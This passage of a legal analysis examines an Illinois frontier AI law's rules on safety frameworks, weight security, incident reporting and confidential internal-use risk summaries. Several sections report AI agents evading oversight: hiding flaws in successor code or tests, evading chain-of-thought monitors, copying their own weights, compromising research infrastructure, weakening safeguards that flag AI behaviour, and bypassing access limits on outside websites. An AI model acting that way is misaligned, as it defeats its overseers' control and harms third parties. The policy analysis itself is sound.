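The rest of a framework depends on internal governance, which is how the company makes sure that its staff carry out the other processes. OpenAI's one-page governance section names the legal entities responsible in the United States and Europe and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail. Anthropic gives responsibility to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant development and release decisions. Employees can report violations anonymously and can choose someone other than that officer to receive the report. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. These arrangements leave records that an auditor could ask for, which a statement that leadership takes safety seriously does not.

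### Risks from internal use

The framework must also explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". AI agents inside a company may write its software, run its experiments and help train later models. An agent that had acquired goals its developers did not intend could hide a flaw in the code for its successor, or in the tests meant to detect such problems.

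OpenAI has tiers for this danger. A model in the second tier can insert subtle flaws that survive expert review. It can also evade people or programs that monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. It applies its risk process to internally deployed models only "in some cases", which could conflict with Illinois law, because a framework there must apply to the developer's frontier models, with no exception for unreleased ones.

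For the automated-research threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed. If Anthropic put these promises into its Illinois framework, they would be a substantial answer, and the public would learn things that only officials would get from the Act's internal-use summaries.

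### A vague promise and a precise one

The wording of a single promise can decide how much the law requires. Here is an invented promise about biological weapons in its vague form:

"If testing indicates significant biological capabilities, we will consider appropriate safeguards before release."

And here is a precise promise about the same danger:

"Before release, we will give 60 biology graduates a set of planning tasks. Half of the graduates will have the model, and half will have only a search engine. If the group with the model completes at least 10 percentage points more of the tasks, we will not release the model until its filters block 98% of a fixed set of 2,000 dangerous requests and an outside team has failed to get round them in 200 hours. If we cannot run the test, we will assume that the model has crossed the threshold."

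Suppose the graduates complete 30% of the tasks with a search engine and 44% with the model. The outside team fails to bypass the filters, which block 1,920 of the 2,000 requests, or 96%. Under the precise promise, the 14-point difference means the model has crossed the threshold, and the filters blocked 40 fewer requests than the required 1,960. The company can't release the model until it improves the filters. If it releases the model anyway, the Attorney General can prove the violation from the company's own test results.

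Under the vague promise, the company could hold a half-hour meeting, agree that the filters are good enough, and release the model that afternoon. It could also skip the meeting by deciding that 14 points is not "significant".

Real promises often fall between these two. OpenAI's commitment to hold a model back until mitigations "sufficiently minimize risk" rules out some releases. The company would clearly violate it by releasing a model after its staff recorded that the risk was too high, but a violation would be much harder to prove if they had recorded, for poor reasons, that the risk was acceptable.

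A precise promise can still be weak. Under the Act, the company could have set its threshold at 60 points, which hardly any model would reach, and required its filters to block only half of the requests. But biologists could read those numbers and object to them, which they can't do with the word "appropriate".

### Reviewing and changing the framework

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A review can end without changes, and the developer need not publish the findings. OpenAI already plans an assessment at least every 12 months that considers factors such as new capabilities, new safeguards and incidents elsewhere in the industry. Its legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed.

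A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act doesn't define "material". Raising a danger threshold or dropping a safeguard would surely count and fixing a spelling mistake would not, but many changes are harder to classify. For example, Anthropic described its April 2026 policy changes as "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged that one changed the substance of its automated-research threshold.

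During the 30 days, the published framework can also differ from the one the company follows. A company could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 5 March, and publish the change on 31 March. The Attorney General could argue that the old text was still binding on 5 March, because a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a developer could excuse almost any violation by claiming to have changed the rule the day before, but the Act doesn't say so directly.

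### May a company weaken its framework?

Nothing in the Act forbids a developer from lowering its standards, and no official has to approve the change. The developer's justification for the change doesn't have to persuade anyone, but it must not be materially false or misleading. If a company wrote that a new test was as strict as the old one when its own researchers had found otherwise, it could be fined for the statement even though the change was lawful. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

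Anthropic wrote that California's law ensures companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", but a company can still abandon them publicly. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have loosened their voluntary policies, and those revisions give some idea of what the Illinois rule would add.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the same revision as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing risks in practice. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a revision can tighten some rules and relax others.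 Under the Illinois Act, the company would write its own justification for such a revision and could put the stricter parts first.

The 2025 version's responses to Critical capabilities, its highest level, were also "not yet specified", as AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. Sixteen months later, in August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. After this finding and the Hugging Face breach, the company paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and said that it would revise the framework again. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's own threshold, together with a serious incident,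 led it to take costly precautions that no law required. But it already had the model while it was still working out what those precautions should be.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy had implied that it would pause development and deployment if it could not keep risks below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new version removed this language and turned a demanding security standard from a company commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry. The old promise was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also added public risk reports every three to six months and a published list of nonbinding safety goals.

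Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected, that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and that governments had moved slowly. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some decided such promises were worthless. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first, but came to think that honesty about what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep. They still worried that competitors would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

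If this policy had been a statutory framework, the Illinois rule would have changed little, because Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the same day. The rule would matter more for changes that a developer publicizes less. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's version history page did not highlight a change to an early promise about its next level of safeguards, although a marked-up PDF linked from the page discussed it. Under the Act, a developer would have to clearly and conspicuously publish a justification for such a change if it was material. The developer would not have to publish a comparison with the old text, so readers would need to have kept a copy of that text to compare the two.

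### What a developer may black out

A developer may redact parts of its published framework when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. For example, it might publish its test for biological capabilities without the questions and explain that they would help someone plan an attack.

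The grounds for redaction are narrower than those some companies use for their own reports. Anthropic allows itself to redact its voluntary risk reports to protect any confidential business information or to meet contractual obligations to third parties. Neither reason would be enough by itself to redact a statutory framework. The Illinois General Assembly used the phrase "confidential business information" in the clause on auditors, where it lets developers impose security rules, but not in the clause on redactions. A developer therefore couldn't remove a passage only because it was commercially awkward.

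No official reviews redactions in advance, but the auditor sees the unredacted framework and must report material departures from any requirement of Section 10, including the redaction rules. A redacted passage presumably still binds the company, since it remains part of the framework. However, only the company, its auditor and perhaps the Attorney General could tell if the company broke it.

### Should companies write their own rules?

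The main criticism of this system is that it rewards vagueness. A company that blocks 96% of dangerous requests can be fined if it promised to block 98%, but faces little risk if it promised only "appropriate" filters. Its lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording. The law may even make frameworks vaguer than when they were voluntary, because breaking a precise promise then risked only embarrassment.

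The same incentive affects how a company applies its thresholds. Williams and Freund note Anthropic's argument that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because expensive safeguards or a pause would follow. The threat of a fine for not adding those safeguards would discourage such declarations further.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* calls California's parallel law mere "disclosure of intentions" and rates it "vague" on safety, mainly because it doesn't prohibit the release of any model. The first description is a little unfair, since California also requires companies to follow what they disclose. SB 315 doesn't prohibit the release of any model either. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights praises the Illinois audit but wants other states to set substantive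 standards for an adequate framework. Trade groups, which opposed the bill, also complained that it lacked standards, but they weren't asking for strict ones.

The usual argument against fixed rules is that they would soon be out of date. Anthropic argues for flexible requirements that don't lock in technical approaches "that may not make sense over time", and its own experience supports this. It found that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so the tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but they couldn't show that it was dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. If legislators had written the tests of 2024 into law, companies would now be spending money on tests that provide little information.

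Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research four times between March 2025 and July 2026. Under the latest revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI makes research much faster but other causes slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is believable. A critic could reply that a company that keeps redefining a threshold as its models approach it should not be the one to set it, and the record fits either explanation.

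This reply works against fixing tests and numbers in a statute, but it is much weaker against minimum standards that an agency can revise. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that any federal law let an agency adjust what frameworks must contain, and suggests that standards could include minimum safety measures drawn from the industry's own commitments. Illinois gave IEMA-OHS no such power over frameworks, but the agency could still publish non-binding guidance. It could build on METR's free template (2025), which is based mainly on the European code of practice and has sections on how a company decides that a risk is acceptable, how effective its mitigations are, and when it expects its models to reach higher danger tiers.

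The Act's requirement that a company describe how it approaches each topic may be its best defence against empty frameworks. A company that writes only that it applies appropriate safeguards has arguably not described how. The Attorney General could treat such a framework as incomplete and seek a penalty without having to prove that the company broke any promise in it. A court would then have to decide how much detail a description needs, and the Act gives almost no guidance on that.

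## What must the framework say about cybersecurity?

The Act's list has one more topic, the security of model weights, and several of the others depend on it. When customers use a model through a developer's website, the developer can screen their questions, watch for misuse and close accounts. These measures don't restrain a thief who runs a copy of the weights on other computers. The developer has usually also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can remove those refusals with further training, which costs far less than building a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as its reason for guarding weights. A theft is also permanent, because the developer can't correct or switch off a copy it doesn't control.

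Someone who gains access to a model's weights can easily carry them away. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although the speaker expected companies to move everything into data centres.

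### What the clause covers

A framework must describe the cybersecurity measures that protect "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Because the clause covers modification, it applies to sabotage as well as theft. For example, an employee could secretly weaken a model's refusals before release without stealing the weights, and the developer would then supply the altered model to its customers.

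"Internal parties" clearly includes employees and contractors. The Act doesn't define "parties", so the term may or may not include the model itself. Google notes that weight security also protects against a model copying itself out of the company. A developer that didn't address this danger under cybersecurity would still have to address it under internal use, where the framework must cover models that circumvent oversight.

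The word "unreleased" is harder to interpret. If a company lets anyone download a model's weights, it has nothing left to protect, and the clause doesn't apply. But customers use most leading models as a service and never receive the weights. In the clause, "unreleased" describes the weights, not the model, so the better reading is that a developer must still explain how it protects them after launch. It would make little sense for that duty to end at launch, since stealing the weights does just as much harm afterward.

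The clause doesn't mention customer data, the computers used for training, or training methods. The omission of training methods may matter most. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, says that such know-how can bring large commercial and strategic advantages and sometimes make dangerous capabilities easier to reach. It is also harder to protect than model weights. A company can keep weights in one secure place, but its know-how is in code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation. A competitor with enough computing power that learned how to train a similar model might not need to steal the weights.

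As with the other topics, the Act sets no minimum standard, so a developer whose weights are stolen has not broken this duty if it followed its published practices. It would break the duty if it promised to require two people's approval for access and then let an engineer copy the weights alone, even if the engineer was honest.

### How to grade security

"We encrypt our weights and monitor access" could describe a system that stops only an amateur hacker or one that stops a foreign intelligence service. The usual way to distinguish such systems is by the five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. Each level is based on the attackers a system should withstand. The researchers also identified 38 routes of attack and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary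 by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

Google's framework recommends a level for each of its main danger thresholds, and adds a level of its own between RAND's second and third.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Models for which Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | None |
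| 2+ (Google's own) | Also insiders and well-resourced groups other than states | Models that could add to severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Models that have substantially accelerated AI progress |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |
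| 5 | Top-priority operations by those states | None |

At the fifth level, attackers may have expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art", according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The 2026 document is a first attempt to write requirements for that level.

Google raised its recommendation for weapons-related models from level 2 to 2+ in April 2026. It argues that a higher level is unnecessary because the people who would gain most from such a model's help are unlikely to be as good at stealing it as a cybercrime syndicate. This argument is weak because the thief and the user can be different people. A syndicate could steal the weights and sell them or post them online, and Google says a leak could be highly damaging. For models that help with cyberattacks, it admits that states might be interested but expects automated defences to limit the harm. It also worries that tighter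 security would slow its research.

These levels are recommendations, and Google can accept a lower one if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google argues that protecting one company's model does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable one elsewhere. That is true, but this rule would let every company cite the others' security as a reason not to improve its own. If Google used the same wording in Illinois, the Attorney General would find it hard to prove a violation merely by showing that a model's security was below the recommended level.

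### What companies say they do

Google says only that its measures for level 2+ "may include" dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks, aimed at dishonest employees, and exercises in which testers imitate well-resourced outside attackers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the attention to insiders but finds that the framework still relies on Google's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

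OpenAI describes its measures more directly but is less clear about which attackers they should stop. It says in its framework that it encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and uses controls such as approval by more than one person. Such approval mainly hinders a lone dishonest employee, or an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. OpenAI doesn't name a RAND level, but it cites outside security audits and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Certification is evidence of a working security program, but it doesn't show whether the program could stop a cybercrime syndicate.

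Anthropic has been clearest about which attackers it plans for. Its 2025 policy aimed for a high level of protection against most theft attempts by criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and untargeted state programs. It excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that corporate spies would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and questions whether Anthropic is secure against them. Outsiders can make this kind of argument only because Anthropic named the groups.

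One of the protections in Anthropic's May 2025 security report is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Stealing the 2-terabyte model described above would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days if the limit were 10 megabits per second. The security team would therefore have much longer to notice the theft.

A company can't publish every detail of its defences without helping attackers, and the Act lets it redact text to protect its cybersecurity. But naming the attackers it expects to stop reveals much less than describing its defences. In its June 2026 proposal for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) suggests that developers describe their security publicly in general terms and give a government agency detailed documents on request. The Act requires the public description but gives IEMA-OHS no express right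 to the documents.

### Thefts that nobody has to report

A company that discovers a theft of its weights may not have to tell the state, because the theft is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The law firm Crowell's summary, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, lists unauthorized access to weights as an incident but omits this condition.

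Suppose that in March criminals copy a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and the developer finds out two days later. Nobody has been hurt, so the 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't start. If someone uses the copy in September and people fall ill, the developer must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that the theft led to the injuries. It may never learn enough, because it has no record of what the thieves asked their copy to do.

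The Act's other duties would catch few thefts, and most of those late:

- A developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours of an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the risk comes from something that already counts as a critical safety incident.
- If a model deceived its developer in order to copy its own weights, the developer would have to report the deception, provided that it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.
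- The yearly auditor would have to describe any material departure from the framework that had allowed the theft. That could be many months later, and the company could redact the published version.
- The company could not falsely tell the public that its weights were safe, but it could say nothing.

A safety employee who believed that the theft created a specific and substantial danger could report it to the Attorney General with legal protection, but wouldn't have to. Illinois's separate data breach law covers personal information such as Social Security numbers, so it wouldn't apply to the theft of weights alone.

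A developer could close the gap itself by promising in its framework to report every theft. Google makes a weaker commitment that could cover a stolen model. It only "aims" to share information with governments if a model that has crossed one of its main thresholds poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

There is a reasonable case for some limit on reporting, because unauthorized access could include an employee opening the wrong folder, and officials would learn little from hundreds of such reports. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal handles this better than the Act. It would exclude mere access but require developers to report any theft of weights, and any deliberate and malicious changes to them, even if no one was hurt. Developers would have 15 days to report, which is slow for a theft. Illinois could adopt the proposal's wider definition and keep its own 72-hour deadline.

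### The Cathedral intrusion and the OpenAI recording device

Two events that became public in October 2026 would have fallen outside the reporting duty. In one, Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the federal government's cost-cutting group DOGE, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents got in through business software Anthropic was using. They reached meeting notes, salary details and staff messages about advanced AI models, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), which relayed a Washington Post account.

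Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached its model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Cathedral called the intrusion a wake-up call for American companies, while Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he said this is hard for companies generally.

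The other case involved an insider. On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, as Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026) reported. Officials allege that the device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

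The weight-security clause does not cover staff messages or executives' conversations, although both can contain the know-how that RAND finds harder to protect than weights. Even with every duty in the Act in force, neither company would have had to report these events as critical safety incidents. The same would have been true if Cathedral had copied Anthropic's weights without hurting anyone. A report would not have informed the public directly, because incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law and IEMA-OHS will publish only anonymised and combined information about them.

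The public would have had each company's description of how it protects its weights and, later, a summary of its yearly audit. The auditor might have mentioned the Cathedral intrusion if Anthropic's framework had promised to vet outside software but the company hadn't done it. But a framework doesn't have to cover sales software or meeting rooms. The public learned of the intrusion because the Washington Post saw Cathedral's draft report, and it learned of the recording device because the Justice Department announced a criminal charge.

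## What must companies disclose about their catastrophic risk assessments?

A safety framework describes how a company plans to look for catastrophic risks. Section 10 of SB 315 also requires large frontier developers to report what they find. When a developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send IEMA-OHS confidential summaries of any assessment of the risk from using its models inside the company. Both duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year before the framework duty.

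### The public summaries

In the public transparency report that accompanies each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model.

For a model that might help with biological weapons, the report could describe a test in which biology graduates planned an experiment with and without the model, and give the difference in their scores. It could add that an outside laboratory designed the tasks but did not see the answers, and that the company's safety committee approved the release. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

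A developer may put all this in its system card, the document on tests and limitations that most leading companies already publish with a new model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the California bill, warned that such cards vary widely in detail, which can create a false impression that some models are safer than others. A model that passed both of its two tests may look safer than one that failed three of twenty. SB 315 doesn't solve this problem, because it sets no minimum number of tests and no standard for reporting them.

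Illinois requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". California and New York have no such rule, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out. The obvious way to comply is to publish a data file that lists the model, danger, test, score and threshold for each entry. A researcher could then write a program that lists every model within five points of its biological weapons threshold, or that flags any score a company has changed since the release. The program could find inconsistencies, but it couldn't show whether the company had run the test properly.

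The Act doesn't define "machine-readable" or set a common layout. A company could argue that an ordinary PDF qualifies because software can extract the text, although that reading would leave the rule with almost no effect. Two companies could also publish data files that nobody can compare, if one reports percentages and the other risk tiers. IEMA-OHS has no express power to prescribe a layout, but it could suggest one.

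Publishing a system card probably doesn't excuse a company from the format rule. Under the Act, a developer that uses a card complies with the paragraphs on what the report must contain, but the format rule is in a separate paragraph. A company that publishes a card would therefore be wise to publish a data file with it.

The largest gap in the public summaries is that companies must publish them only when they release a model. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, the public gets no transparency report during those months, and if the company never releases the model, the public never gets one.

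### Why internal use has its own duty

Companies now use their models heavily before and between releases. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's research staff use coding agents to write software, run experiments and fix faults with limited supervision. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a human worked. Before June, the humans still worked more hours than the agents.

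OpenAI published newer figures in November. In October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the improvement may come from researchers giving the agents more suitable tasks. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

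For a disclosure duty, how much a company uses AI agents matters as much as how often they succeed, because an agent that fails at its task still has access to the company's systems. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day in October at list prices, about four times the mid-August figure, though some of that rise may reflect a switch to more expensive models. Anthropic likewise reports that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervised. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the figure.

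AI agents inside these companies have also acted in ways nobody asked for. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October, it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Such behaviour is very close to the risk of "circumventing oversight mechanisms" that an Illinois framework must address.

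Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages

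Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and described the impact as minimal. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

None of this came close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the company was testing the agents or using them for its own work when they acted on outside computers. A law that required disclosure only at release could miss a more capable model doing something worse in the same circumstances.

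### How the summaries became confidential

The confidential reporting route comes from California's SB 53. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill would require public disclosure from the largest AI companies. Amendments on 5 September removed risk assessments of models used internally from the public disclosure requirements. Companies would instead send summaries to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the state would keep them confidential.

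The committee analysis lists this among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", along with the removal of independent audits and the cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) likewise reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

The committee's reason for requiring the summaries at all was that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment", while transparency reports cover only released models. This is a good argument for making companies disclose internal use, but not for limiting that disclosure to the state.

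The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to reporting every three months, even though the filings would be confidential. In a joint letter quoted in the Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), they called it "unnecessary" and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the filings. They cited California's expert working group as warning against this level of disclosure, but the passage they quoted is milder. In it, the group says that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, and that specific details about concrete vulnerabilities need more care. A confidential summary seems to fit that advice well.

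Anthropic supported SB 53 and counted the confidential summaries among the bill's merits. It wrote that the bill's requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

### Who sets the schedule

A developer must send its summaries every three months unless it chooses "another reasonable schedule". It must give that schedule to IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General in writing, "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency". The words "agreed upon", which aren't in the Californian text, can be read in two ways.

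Suppose a developer tells IEMA-OHS that it will file once a year. On a narrow reading, the agency must agree only to updates, meaning later changes to the schedule, so the developer could start filing yearly without permission if that schedule is reasonable. Courts often apply a phrase like this only to the words nearest to it. On a broad reading, the agency must agree to the schedule itself and could hold the developer to filing every three months.

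Wilson Sonsini describes the duty as "quarterly (or otherwise agreed)", which fits the broad reading. However, the firm uses the same words for the California and New York laws, and California's law doesn't mention agreement, so the wording may just be loose.

The comma before "as appropriate" is probably weak evidence that the phrase applies to the whole arrangement, because the Californian text has the same comma and the phrase most naturally describes the updates there. A better argument for this broad reading is that, under the narrow one, IEMA-OHS would have no say when a developer first chose a yearly schedule but could block a later change to a six-monthly one. It is hard to see why legislators would have wanted that. The agency could avoid most of the problem by telling developers, before the first filings, which schedules it considers reasonable.

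The filing interval matters because internal use is changing quickly. Agent use by OpenAI's median researcher, measured by value, roughly quadrupled in about two months. If a company makes an assessment in early January and files the summary on 31 March, the summary may describe conditions that no longer exist. On a yearly schedule, the assessment could be almost a year old when the agency receives it.

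### Who may read the summaries

IEMA-OHS, in consultation with the Attorney General, must set up a mechanism for large developers to submit the summaries confidentially. Both offices must take "all necessary precautions" to protect the reports and limit access to personnel with "a specific need to know". The Act leaves the technical details to them and doesn't require, for example, encryption or a log of who opens each file.

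The trade groups' worry about theft deserves some weight, because a summary might reveal that an unreleased model exists, what it can do, and which monitoring software it can evade. If Cathedral's agents could get into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, a state emergency agency's filing system could be an easier target. But the company writes the summary and can leave out the details that would help an attacker most.

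The Act's redaction rules cover only documents that a developer publishes, so a developer can't cite trade secrets to redact the summaries it sends to IEMA-OHS. It can still withhold much the same information by writing a shorter summary, and it doesn't have to describe what it omitted or why.

The state's Freedom of Information Act normally lets anyone request government records. SB 315 exempts "any report of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use", so the public can't use the Act to obtain the summaries. The exemption doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own summary.

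### What the state may do with them

The Act requires IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General to review developers' critical safety incident reports, but it does not require them to review internal-use summaries. The agency could legally leave the summaries unread.

An official who found something alarming in a summary would have few formal powers. Each large developer must name a contact person to receive questions from IEMA-OHS about the Act, but it doesn't have to answer them. The agency can't demand the full assessment behind a summary or order a company to restrict or stop its use of a model. If the summary was materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could seek a penalty, because the prohibition on such statements isn't limited to public ones.

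The Act also doesn't make clear whether the agency may share an internal-use summary. It allows IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General to pass critical safety incident reports to legislators, the Governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, but that clause doesn't mention these summaries. Courts sometimes infer that legislators meant to exclude whatever they left off such a list, and the need-to-know rule also supports that reading.

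Suppose a summary describes an unreleased model that can break into the control systems of power stations. The federal cybersecurity agency and the companies that run the stations would be the obvious people to warn. IEMA-OHS could argue that a federal specialist counts as "personnel with a specific need to know", since the Act doesn't limit the phrase to state employees. That reading is possible but strained, and an official might hesitate to rely on it. It would be safer to ask the developer to give the warning itself. An express exception for emergencies in the Act would have been better.

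Sharing the summaries with the Attorney General is easier to justify. Developers send them only to IEMA-OHS, but the Attorney General must protect "any reports related to internal use", and that duty makes sense only if the office may hold such reports.

The agency can inform the public only through its yearly report, which must include "information that the Agency deems relevant to frontier model safety". This could include general findings from the summaries. For example, the agency might report that four companies had assessed internal use during the year and that two had found models evading their monitors. It would have to leave out anything that compromised trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Perhaps six companies would file, so readers might guess which ones the findings described.

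All this depends on having staff who can understand the filings. California's floor analysis estimated that Cal OES's work under SB 53, including receiving the summaries, might cost in the low millions of dollars a year. Illinois can recover its costs from the large developers, so a lack of money need not prevent hiring, but the Act doesn't require IEMA-OHS to employ anyone with AI expertise.

### What counts as "any assessment"?

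A developer has to summarise only the risk assessments it has made, so its summaries may not be "regular", as the Illinois Senate Republicans describe them. If it made no assessments in the past three months, it has nothing to send, and the Act doesn't require it to say so. IEMA-OHS would then not know whether a company that sent nothing had made no assessment or had failed to report one. The agency could reduce this problem by adding a box to its filing form for companies with nothing to report, though it might not be able to make them tick it.

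A company's duty to assess comes only through its framework. A company that promises to assess every model before more than 100 employees use it must do so and then summarise the result, but one that promises to assess internal use "where appropriate" may have very little to assess or summarise. Until the framework duty begins in 2028, the Illinois summaries will depend on assessments companies make for other reasons, including their Californian frameworks.

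The Act doesn't define "assessment", so a company might classify an engineer's memo raising concerns as a discussion rather than an assessment. A company might also claim that an assessment which found no material risk was not an assessment of "catastrophic risk", since the definition of that term covers only foreseeable and material risks. This claim should fail because the clause on the filing mechanism refers to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", and a company can assess that potential and find it small.

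"Internal use" is the hardest term to interpret. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, while the duty to send summaries mentions only internal use. A company could therefore argue that testing a model is part of developing it and falls outside the duty. Anthropic's October title also separates the two, referring to "evaluations and internal use". The breach of Hugging Face happened during testing, so on this reading one of the most serious known events of 2026 might never have had to appear in a summary. The Attorney General could reply that running a model on a task is using it, whatever the purpose. That is the more natural meaning of the word, but the Act does not settle the question.

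No clause prescribes a summary's length or contents either. A company could try to comply with this invented example:

"We assessed catastrophic risk from internal use this quarter and found it acceptable."

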